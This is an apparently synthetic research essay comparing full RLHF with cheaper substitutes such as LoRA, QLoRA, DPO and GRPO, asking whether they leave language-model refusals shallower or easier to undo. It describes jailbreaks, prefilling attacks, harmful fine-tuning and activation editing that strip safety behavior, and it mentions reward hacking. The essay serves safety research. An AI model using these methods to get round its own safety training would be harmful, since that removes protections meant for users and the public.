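# Do cheap substitutes for RLHF make a language model's safety behavior shallower or easier to undo?

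## Full RLHF, its cheaper substitutes, and what shallow and fragile mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. After its initial training on a very large body of text, it will continue almost any passage, including a request for help with a crime. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and developers have used it since to make models helpful, pleasant to talk to and unlikely to assist with dangerous requests. Researchers call this last trait safety behavior, and they mostly measure refusal.

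The classic form of RLHF keeps four large networks in memory at once and trains two of them. Teams with only a few graphics processors (GPUs) therefore train a small add-on instead of the whole model, learn from stored comparisons instead of fresh answers, or shrink the helper networks. These substitutes often come close to classic RLHF on tests of general quality, but we learn little from these tests about how deep the change in the model goes or how much of it survives further training.

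### The full pipeline

A textbook on the method, Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model learns to imitate example answers through next-token prediction, as in its original training, but only the answers count toward the loss (the number that training reduces). OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage for InstructGPT, the model whose training method ChatGPT followed.

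Next comes the reward model. People, or nowadays often another AI system, look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers take a copy of the SFT model, replace its output layer with one that gives a single number, and train it to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss is

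$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters. A reward of 3 means nothing by itself.

Reinforcement learning is the last step. The model in training, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the policy's weights shift toward whatever scored well. The objective is

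$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy $\pi$. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the policy and a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a policy trained only to maximize its score will find answers that score well for bad reasons. Because the penalty also keeps the policy close to the model it started from, full RLHF limits change by design, and small changes are not unique to the cheaper substitutes.

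The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, list the four networks it needs at minimum: the policy, the frozen reference model, the frozen reward model, and a critic, which trains alongside the policy. One round of training runs like this:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model gives each finished answer one score, and a KL penalty lowers the reward at tokens where the policy has drifted from the reference model.
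3. The critic predicts, at every token, how much reward is still to come. The gap between what came and what the critic predicted is the token's advantage.
4. The policy raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. If a token's probability has already moved in the desired direction by more than a set fraction, commonly around 20 percent, the update for that token stops. PPO calls this clipping.
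5. The critic adjusts its predictions toward the rewards that came.

The critic is meant to reduce noise. An answer may run to several hundred tokens but get only one score, and the critic spreads that score over the tokens. The single score also makes the critic hard to train because, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out, the reward usually arrives only at the last token, while the critic has to be accurate at every token.

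Full RLHF means training all of a model's weights online (on answers from the current policy) against a learned reward model, with a critic about as large as the policy. This definition is more a reference point than a description of current practice. Lambert says that leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of post-training, and that some recipes involve training several specialist models and then distilling them into one.

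### What each substitute removes

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) removes most of the training from the weights. A network's layers consist largely of matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the layer's input. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each such matrix $W_0$ and add to it the product of two thin ones:

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$, where the rank $r$ is small. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as it did before when training begins. LoRA trains $r(d+k)$ numbers for each such matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of a 4096 by 4096 matrix and a rank of 8, for which LoRA trains 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 numbers, 1/256 of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

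After training, a developer can add $BA$ into $W_0$ and release one ordinary matrix that doesn't show the update separately. LoRA also covers a range of settings. With adapters on all matrices and a rank as high as the matrices allow, it roughly recovers full training. Hu and colleagues put adapters only on the attention matrices, the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, could not match full fine-tuning with a common version of that setup. They needed adapters on every linear layer, while the rank made no difference. A poor result for LoRA may therefore be due to where the adapters were placed.

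QLoRA, the method of Dettmers and colleagues, also shrinks the frozen part by storing each base weight in 4 bits instead of 16, a form of quantization. The software converts a weight back to 16 bits whenever a computation needs it. Training updates only the adapters, which stay in 16-bit precision. QLoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on one professional GPU.

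Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves the training of weights alone and removes the separate reward model, the critic and the generation of fresh answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the RLHF objective above and works out which policy would be optimal for a given reward. Turned around, that relation expresses the reward in terms of the policy, and the reward model drops out. What remains is a loss on stored pairs of answers:

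$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the chosen answer has become since training began from the frozen reference model. The second measures the same for the rejected answer. $\beta$ has the same role as in the RLHF objective, and the sigmoid turns the gap into a probability that the policy ranks the pair correctly. At the start both ratios equal 1, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1, and the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 2 while that of the rejected answer has fallen by 3, the number inside the sigmoid is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.47.

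The loss depends only on the gap, so it is also 0.47 if the chosen answer has become less likely by 2 and the rejected one less likely by 7. Lambert says that in practice both probabilities commonly fall, the rejected one further, and some probability moves to text that appears in neither answer. This is a slight concern when the chosen answer is a refusal, because training can make that refusal less likely.

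Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps the online loop and the reward model and removes the critic. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. With four answers scoring 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the best gets about +1.4, the worst −1.4 and the middle two get zero. GRPO requires generating more answers (*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question), and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the quality of the signal depends on the group size and on how varied the rewards are. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, four near-identical refusals scoring 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89 get the same advantages as the four very different answers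 above. In safety training, trivial differences between refusals can therefore count as much as the difference between refusing and complying. Some variants of GRPO drop the division for related reasons.

A team can also keep PPO as it is and shrink the reward model and the critic. The reward model can be smaller than the policy, and it is easy to store in 4 bits because it is frozen during reinforcement learning. Shrinking the critic is a bigger change. Developers usually start the critic as a copy of the reward model, as InstructGPT did, so a critic of a different size needs a different starting point. Shrinking either model saves computing time as well as memory, because the reward model scores every answer and the critic makes a prediction at every token.

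### Memory for a model of 7 billion parameters

The savings come from the fact that training a parameter takes roughly eight times as much memory as storing it. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts 16 bytes for each parameter trained with Adam, the most common optimizer: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen parameter takes only the 2 bytes for its weight. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this convention.

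A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB in training and 14 GB when frozen. The figures below are in gigabytes and exclude activations, the intermediate results that the network stores while it computes.

| Setup | Policy | Reference | Reward model | Critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, all weights | 112 | 14 | 14 | 112 | 252 |
| PPO, all weights, critic of 1 billion parameters | 112 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 156 |
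| GRPO, all weights | 112 | 14 | 14 | none | 140 |
| DPO, all weights | 112 | 14 | none | none | 126 |
| PPO with LoRA, four separate copies | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 56 |
| GRPO with LoRA | 14 | shared | 14 | none | 28 |
| DPO with LoRA | 14 | shared | none | none | 14 |
| DPO with QLoRA | 5 | shared | none | none | 5 |

"Shared" refers to a technique that Santacroce and colleagues used for PPO. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so switching off the adapters restores the reference model without storing a second copy. This also works for DPO and GRPO. The adapters take little memory. At rank 8, on two matrices in each of 32 layers, they have about 4 million parameters, which take 67 MB including everything Adam needs. Dettmers and colleagues measured the 5 GB figure for a 4-bit base model of this size.

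The critic and the full-weight policy take up nearly all of the memory. Cutting the reward model to 1 billion parameters saves 12 of the 252 GB, and storing it in 4 bits saves a little less. Cutting the critic to the same size saves 96 GB. Training offline saves little memory, since full-weight DPO needs only 14 GB less than full-weight GRPO. It mainly saves time, because it skips most of the inference (running the models without updating them). When Santacroce and colleagues ran PPO with LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, inference took 17.2 of the 18.8 seconds per training sample.

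These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and other conventions give other totals. The 780 GB that Dettmers and colleagues quote for a 65-billion-parameter model implies about 12 bytes per parameter, not 16. For PPO with LoRA, Santacroce and colleagues measured 53 GB of model memory, close to the 56 in the table. Their figure for full PPO, 220 GB per GPU with activations included, is scaled up from other measurements because they never ran full PPO, citing its "extreme cost". This problem recurs in research on the subject, since the people who most need a substitute for full RLHF often can't run full RLHF for comparison.

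### Why "cheap against full" is several comparisons

A team can choose separately which weights to train, which loss to use, whether to train on fresh or stored answers, how large the reward model is and how large the critic is. For example, it can run online reinforcement learning with LoRA, or DPO on all weights. According to the table, GRPO with LoRA needs less than a quarter of the memory of full-weight DPO, although people usually think of DPO as the option that needs fewer resources.

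Experiments have tested some of these decisions separately. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) kept reinforcement learning online but put LoRA adapters on the reward model, the policy and the critic. They used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, instead of PPO. The reinforcement learning step still needed about three quarters of the peak memory of full training, a much smaller saving than the table suggests. Part of the difference is probably the memory used by activations, which LoRA doesn't eliminate.

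Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, kept the DPO loss fixed and varied only how often they updated the model generating the training answers to match the model being trained. The settings ranged from never, which is ordinary offline DPO, to after every step. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had a judge model compare the trained model's answers with a baseline's. After a correction for length, the judge preferred the trained model's answers 53 percent of the time for offline DPO, 83 percent for online DPO and 75 percent for GRPO. These results don't concern safety, but they show how comparing methods by name can mislead. If the study had compared only offline DPO with GRPO, the gap would have looked like a weakness of the DPO loss, when most of it seems to come from training on answers generated by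 an outdated model.

Low-budget recipes often change several things at once, such as using LoRA together with DPO on a public dataset. If such a model easily loses its refusals, we can't tell from that result alone which change was responsible. A cheap method also doesn't always mean a small budget. Lambert lists Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or one of its variants.

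### Shallow and fragile

The worry about cheap alignment is usually that the safety is "only skin deep". This combines two claims that need different evidence, that the safety behavior is shallower and that it is easier to undo.

A change is shallow if it is confined to a few output tokens, a few directions in the model's internal activity or a few layers, and the old behavior is still intact underneath. Researchers locate the change by comparing the model's probabilities before and after alignment token by token, or by comparing its weights and activations layer by layer. There is evidence, for example, that safety training mainly alters the first few tokens of an answer.

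Safety behavior is fragile if it takes little effort to undo or get around. The only way to test for fragility is to try to undo the behavior or get around it.

Shallowness and fragility may well go together, and shallowness could plausibly cause fragility, because an attacker would only have to target one place. But neither property implies the other. A refusal habit confined to the opening words of a response could survive months of further training on tasks that never affect those words, and a change spread across every layer could vanish after a short training run that pushes all those layers back. Low rank is distinct from both properties. A LoRA update has low rank, but it can change every layer and affect every token. It can be removed by subtraction, but only by someone who has the adapter or the original weights, and anyone with the original weights can discard full RLHF just as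 easily by going back to them. Whether low rank makes a safety change shallower or more fragile in any sense that matters is a question for theory and experiment.

Researchers use four main tests of fragility. In jailbreaking, they leave the model unchanged and look for prompts that stop it from refusing, using role-play, disguised wording or strings of characters found by a computer search. In harmless fine-tuning, they train the model further on innocent material, such as mathematics problems or customer service dialogues, and check whether this weakens its refusals. In harmful fine-tuning, they deliberately train the model to comply with harmful requests, which can be very cheap for models with public weights. In activation editing, they change the signals passing between layers while the model runs, for instance by suppressing a pattern that accompanies refusal.

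These tests measure different things. Jailbreaks and activation edits test the aligned model without changing its weights, while the two kinds of fine-tuning change them. Initial safety is how safely a model behaves right after alignment. Durability is how much of that behavior remains after further training. A model can be hard to jailbreak and still lose its refusals after brief fine-tuning on harmless data such as recipes, or the reverse. Developers can use LoRA to install safety behavior, and attackers can use it to remove that behavior. If a LoRA attack removes the safety behavior of a model aligned with full RLHF, that is evidence about how durable full RLHF is, not about whether safety installed with LoRA is worse.

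### Measuring safety, and what makes a comparison fair

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. If a model complies with 30 out of 200, the rate is 15 percent, and lower is safer. The rate depends heavily on how a study judges compliance. Some studies count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, while others have a second language model read each answer. Small test sets also add noise. With 100 requests and a true rate of 10 percent, chance typically moves the result by about 3 points in either direction. A model that refuses everything scores zero, so the rate means little without a check that the model still answers ordinary questions.

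Attack success rate also treats every compliant answer alike, though a model can agree to help and then produce nonsense. This matters here because fine-tuning and activation edits can damage a model's abilities along with its refusals. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, instead scores how useful the answer would be to someone with bad intentions. A refusal gets 0. Otherwise a grader rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, and the two ratings combine into a score between 0 and 1. If a model agrees to help but then rambles, and its answer is rated 1 for specificity and 2 for persuasiveness, the score is 0.125, while a simple attack success rate would count the answer as a full success. The two measures can therefore rank the same pair of models differently, especially when one has become less capable.

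Durability is harder to compare than initial safety when models start at different levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A is aligned with full RLHF and starts at an attack success rate of 2 percent, while model B is aligned with a cheap method and starts at 20 percent. After both go through the same harmless fine-tuning, A's rate is 22 percent and B's is 35 percent. A is still the safer model, but its rate rose by 20 points and B's by only 15, and A's rate grew elevenfold while B's did not even double. These changes don't show which method gave the longer-lasting safety, because B had less safety to lose. Comparing only the final rates doesn't show it either, because A may have finished lower only because it started lower.

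A fair test starts with models that are equally safe. An experimenter can save copies of each model during alignment, choose one copy of each so that the pair has matching attack success rates and similar general ability, and then train both further with the same data, learning rate and number of steps. Few studies do all of this. The next best studies report attack success rates before and after the further training, so readers can see the starting gap.

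Even equal starting rates can mislead, particularly near zero. Suppose two models always pick their most likely next token, and one begins a refusal with a probability of 99 percent and the other with 60 percent. Both refuse every time and score zero, but a small change is enough to make the second model stop refusing and may not be enough for the first. Using harder test prompts or measuring the probabilities directly would reveal the difference.

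Results also depend on the starting model. Many experiments apply the substitute to a model that its developer has already aligned, as Lanchantin and colleagues did when they started with an "Instruct" version of Llama. This is sensible for studying helpfulness, but in a safety experiment it means most of the refusals came from the developer's post-training and the substitute at best preserved or refined them. To learn what safety behavior LoRA or DPO can produce, an experimenter has to start with a model that doesn't yet refuse.

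## What theory predicts about how deep and lasting each method's changes are

Few experiments compare the durability of equally safe models, so it helps to know what theory predicts. The relevant theories were mostly developed to answer other questions, such as why DPO produces odd answers or why fine-tuned models forget old skills. We therefore have to infer much of what they imply about the durability of safety training.

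### What the DPO loss leaves open

DPO and PPO start from the same objective but can produce different policies. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every policy PPO can reach by optimizing a reward model fitted to the comparisons also minimizes the DPO loss. They also proved that some policies that minimize the DPO loss can't be reached by PPO in this way.

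One half of the proof starts from the DPO loss, which is the reward model's loss with the reward rewritten as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The two losses therefore have the same minimum. PPO's best policy for a well-fitted reward model is the one whose rewritten reward matches that model, so it also minimizes the DPO loss. If PPO can exploit an error in the reward model, the resulting policy is also a valid DPO solution, so DPO is not immune to reward hacking.

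For the other half, Xu and colleagues give a counterexample with three possible responses and a single comparison. For example, the preferred response could be a refusal, the rejected one a harmful answer, and the third a response that nobody compared with either.

| | Refusal | Harmful answer | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One of DPO's solutions | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

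The DPO loss here is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, where $a$ is the probability of the refusal and $b$ is that of the harmful answer. It reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b$ is zero, regardless of the third response's probability. Above the minimum, the loss still depends only on the ratio of $b$ to $a$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a policy that gives the refusal a probability of 0.8, the harmful answer 0.008 and the third response 0.192 has a loss of 0.49. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.899 has the same loss, because the harmful answer is still a hundredth as likely as the refusal. In this second policy, training on a preference for refusing has cut the refusal's probability from 50 percent to 10 percent. PPO can't produce that result because its optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities, and the third response's probability starts at zero.

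The example depends heavily on that zero, but a real language model gives every response some probability, however small. If the reference probabilities were 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, PPO could also produce a policy that gives the third response nine times the refusal's probability. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the reward model would only have to score the third response 0.54 higher than the refusal, and the single comparison in the data does not prevent this. If the reward model scored the third response and the refusal equally, and the harmful answer far lower, PPO would refuse about 96 percent of the time.

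So for real models, the strict difference between the two sets of solutions mostly disappears, but the methods still differ in which responses they evaluate during training. PPO generates responses that are not in the dataset, scores them with the reward model, and applies the KL penalty to them, while DPO has no such step. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that DPO could raise the probability of a response outside the data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23, while the KL penalty restrained PPO even though its reward model made similar mistakes. Very small reward models are therefore a concern, because PPO's advantage here depends partly on sensible scores for unfamiliar responses.

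The theorem concerns where training can end, so it is an argument about initial safety. Xu and colleagues' experiments, which favor PPO, also compare models right after training. The theorem bears on durability only indirectly. If DPO moves probability from a harmful answer to an irrelevant one, the attack success rate falls, but the model hasn't learned much of a refusal habit that could survive later training.

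Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, reach a similar worry by looking at the gradient. They treat each response as a single token. For a refusal paired with a harmful answer, DPO pushes the refusal's score up and the harmful answer's score down with the same weight,

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta C}}$$

where $C$ is how much more the refusal's log-probability has risen than the harmful answer's since training began. At the start $C$ is zero and the weight is 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the value they used in their experiments, the weight falls to 0.12 when $C$ reaches 4 and to 0.007 when it reaches 10. Since only the gap counts, DPO all but stops at that point even if the refusal has itself become less likely.

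Online reinforcement learning also stops changing the model once all the sampled answers to a prompt are refusals with about the same reward, because their advantages are then close to zero (unless GRPO's division by the standard deviation inflates them). But by then the model actually refuses, whereas DPO can stop once the harmful answer has become sufficiently less likely relative to the refusal. This difference seems to me the more robust part of the case against DPO, because it doesn't depend on a response having zero probability.

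Zhao and colleagues' remedy, DOOR, splits the loss into two parts. The first is supervised training on refusals, including refusals that come after the opening words of a harmful answer. Its push toward refusal doesn't fade just because the harmful answer has become unlikely. The second part lowers the probability of harmful answers relative to the reference model. A variant, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot".

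In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate was 54.7 percent for the original model, 21.0 percent after DPO, 5.5 percent after DOOR and 3.4 percent after W-DOOR. Supervised training on refusals with the same kind of harmful openings lowered the rate to 7.1 percent by itself, so most of DOOR's advantage over DPO doesn't need the second part of its loss. Adding such openings to DPO's data also helped. The training methods helped little against attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The success rate after DPO was 52.1 percent, the same as for the original model, and 44.7 percent after W-DOOR.

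These results come from jailbreak tests. Zhao and colleagues compared DPO with other offline losses, not with PPO, and didn't fine-tune the finished models further. The results support the prediction that plain DPO gives weaker refusals, but not yet the prediction that further fine-tuning removes those refusals sooner.

### Why online training stays close to the starting model

Other research compares methods by how far they move the model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that among the policies that solve a new task, online reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model in KL divergence, even without a KL penalty.

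Suppose a model answers a question correctly in wording A 30 percent of the time, correctly in wording B 10 percent of the time, and incorrectly the other 60 percent. Online training samples from these answers and reinforces the correct ones. If it simply discarded the wrong answers, A would rise to 75 percent and B to 25 percent, and the KL divergence from the starting model would be $\log(1/0.4)$, or 0.92, the minimum for any policy that is always correct. Supervised training on a dataset that always uses wording B would also produce a perfect score, but at a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.30. Supervised training moves the model toward the dataset's wording, and whoever wrote the dataset had no reason to choose wording the model already favored.

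Shenfeld and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If rewards are either 0 or 1, policy gradient training (the family that includes PPO and GRPO) ends at the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, among all the policies that the network can represent and that always earn the reward. The proof assumes that at least one such policy exists and that the set of representable policies has a regular geometric shape. Neural networks generally don't meet the second condition, so the theorem is better read as an explanation of a tendency than as a guarantee.

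The experiments do show this tendency. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, and measured how much its scores on unrelated benchmarks fell. When the two methods reached similar scores on the new task, GRPO caused much less forgetting. KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting across the language models and 96 percent in a toy task with handwritten digits. In the toy task, measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58 percent. SimPO, an offline preference loss related to DPO, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that forgetting depends on whether the model generates its training answers as it trains, not on whether the loss includes bad examples.

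Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, came to much the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5 points, while GRPO caused no average drop. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most settings. Supervised training on answers the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting, but having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it. This helps teams with little compute, because generating answers once per pass takes much less compute than generating them at every step.

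They also compared GRPO with a version of REINFORCE that has no advantage estimate. REINFORCE learned much less, gaining 7.5 points on an arithmetic task where GRPO gained 60.4, but it forgot as little as GRPO did. In theory, an advantage estimate reduces noise without changing the expected direction of training. Together, the theory and this result suggest that a small or missing critic should make learning slower or noisier without making the result more fragile. This is only a rough expectation, because PPO's critic can also bias the updates.

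The two groups disagree about how much KL explains. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on general knowledge, the dataset from a larger model moved it further than the dataset of its own earlier answers (a KL of 48.4 against 39.3) but caused less forgetting (28.9 points against 34.6). KL separates online from offline training well but is less reliable for ranking offline methods.

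For our question, the order of training matters more than this disagreement. Both groups started with instruction-tuned models and then taught them something new. Chen and colleagues included two safety benchmarks among the old skills, though they averaged them with the rest. Their results are evidence that existing safety behavior survives better if the later training is online. But the debate about substitutes for RLHF is mostly about the training that first instills safety behavior, and neither group instilled it with reinforcement learning and then checked whether it survived other training.

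I think the theory suggests, if anything, that a method that changes a model less makes changes that are less lasting. If a model refuses a harmful request 5 percent of the time, then by the reasoning above, the closest policy that always refuses gives the model's own refusals 20 times their original probability, at a KL divergence of about 3. Once the opening words have made a refusal certain, every later token has the same probability as before training. The solution doesn't specify what follows a harmful opening, because the new policy never produces one. The old behavior could be fully intact there, which would make the change shallow almost by definition.

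A small KL can therefore mean that training preserved unrelated skills, that it was too shallow to change the harmful behavior, or both. Zhao and colleagues' measurements are consistent with shallow training. In their models, DPO mostly changed the first few tokens of answers, while the models that best resisted prefilling differed much more from the original model, and more evenly across the answer. They conclude that stronger robustness requires a larger departure from the unaligned model.

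### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that safety training is fragile mainly because there is so little of it. A model is pretrained on trillions of tokens and aligned on a tiny fraction of that. They claim that later fine-tuning disturbs what the model learned from the smaller dataset far more than what it learned from the larger one.

Their theory treats a language model as a file compressor, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in few bits, and the usual training loss is the length of that encoding. They represent all the responses in a dataset as a branching tree of possible next tokens, and assume that a model of a given size can capture the tree only down to a certain depth. They then analyze how well one model compresses three datasets at once: a large one for the original training, a small one for alignment and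 a very small one for later fine-tuning. As the fine-tuning dataset grows, compression of the alignment data worsens about $k$ times as fast as compression of the original data, where $k$ is the size of the original dataset divided by the size of the alignment dataset. For example, a hypothetical 10 trillion tokens of original text and 100 million tokens of alignment data would give a $k$ of 100,000.

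Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same pull stretches the weak spring much more than the stiff one, and a larger dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring.

The theory needs strong assumptions. The probabilities in all three trees must follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution, which the authors call the main theoretical limitation. The theory also assumes that the model learns from all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them in sequence, which is why people worry about forgetting. Finally, the theory doesn't include the training method, so it predicts the same result for PPO, DPO and supervised fine-tuning if the amount of data is the same. It isn't clear how to count the data for online training, which may generate a huge number of answers from a modest set of prompts. Elasticity favors online methods if all of those answers count,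 but favors neither online nor offline methods if only the human comparisons count.

The experiments test two consequences, one of which is resistance, the claim that a model moves back toward its original behavior more easily than it moves away. The team saved three checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning, then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones. Training toward the earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. I consider this weak evidence, because the differences on safety data were often tiny (for example, 0.2320 against 0.2327 for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model) and the loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are.

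The other, more surprising consequence is rebound. The team trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safety training started out safer, but they became unsafe faster and ended up less safe than the models with less. Their safer starting point could explain the faster fall, but not why they ended up less safe. Rebound was also stronger in larger models and in models with more original training.

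If this holds generally, a stronger alignment method might make a model safer at release but make that safety easier to undo afterward. However, Ji and colleagues always installed the safe behavior with supervised fine-tuning. They used DPO in one set of experiments, but only to reverse trained behavior, and those experiments dealt with the sentiment of film reviews rather than safety. Their remark that the choice of algorithm doesn't affect elasticity therefore applies only to removing alignment.

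More recent work supports the idea that fine-tuning moves models back toward their pretrained state. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on harmless instructions and compared the effects of examples that produced gradients of different sizes. The examples with the largest gradients, which often called for very short answers, left a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model closer to its pretrained version (a KL of 0.14, against 0.18 for examples with medium gradients) and further from its aligned one (0.25 against 0.17). But when they tested directly whether these gradients point back toward the pretrained weights, they found only modest effects, and only in the last layer. The results also suggest that the kind of later data matters, whereas the elasticity theorem accounts only for its amount.

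### Driving and rebound forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, follow the change step by step. They define an alignment score $S$ as the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer, averaged over prompts, and work out how one small step of supervised fine-tuning changes it. In the simplest case, with answers of one token and no spillover between tokens, the change is

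$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, S(1-S)\Big[(q^+ - q^-)\cdot p \;-\; S\sum_i (q_i^+)^2 \;+\; (1-S)\sum_i (q_i^-)^2\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p$ is the distribution of answers in the training data, $q^+$ is the model's distribution over its safe answers and $q^-$ is its distribution over its unsafe ones. The first term in the brackets is the driving force. It is positive if the training data looks more like the model's safe answers than its unsafe ones. The other two terms are the rebound force, which for a mostly safe model pulls the score down.

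The sums of squares measure how narrow each distribution is. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of the time and its unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten options. The rebound force is −0.89 if the model has a single stock refusal, but only −0.17 if it has five equally likely ones. Training on unrelated data, for which the driving force is near zero, should therefore wear down refusals about five times as fast in the model with a single stock refusal.

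Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safety data, ranging from a fixed refusal template to answers in varied styles. Among models compared at the same safety rate, those trained on the narrower sets lost safety faster during later training, both on harmful data and on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Matching the safety rates makes this better evidence about durability than most, although the study compares datasets, not alignment methods.

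The formula also predicts what Huang and colleagues call rehearsal priming. Later training can push the score back to where it started without fully erasing what alignment did to $q^+$. If the model's few remaining safe answers still resemble the alignment data, the driving force is large as soon as training on that data resumes. For example, a refusal that makes up 80 percent of a model's remaining safe answers contributes 0.8 to the driving force, compared with 0.1 in a model that never learned it. In experiments, the team aligned models for different lengths of time, reversed the alignment until the scores were near the baseline, and then aligned them again. The longer the first alignment had lasted, the faster the second one went. The same happened in the harmful direction, so a model that was misaligned and then repaired can relapse after a few training steps.

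A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests may still keep a trace of its safety training, and brief retraining on safety may be enough to restore the refusals. Measuring only how fast safety behavior disappears would not show whether methods differ in how easily it can be restored.

The theory covers supervised fine-tuning with limited data, and it assumes that the way training on one example affects others stays roughly stable. The paper leaves DPO and RLHF for future work. Still, the formula suggests that online training should have a weaker rebound than fine-tuning on a dataset of near-identical refusals. In the idealized case above, online training keeps the model's own refusals in their original proportions, while the dataset collapses them into one. A real reward model might reverse this by consistently scoring one phrasing higher.

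### Where the predictions conflict

Predictions conflict most sharply for strongly aligned models. According to Ji and colleagues, these models revert faster. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the rebound was rapid regardless of how long the first alignment had lasted, and their formula includes the factor $S(1-S)$, which shrinks as the score $S$ approaches 1. For a model with one stock refusal and unrelated later data, the predicted loss of safety is fastest when the model refuses about two thirds of the time, and roughly 15 times slower when it refuses 99 percent of the time. The formula therefore predicts that a model that refuses very reliably will lose safety slowly at first and then quickly.

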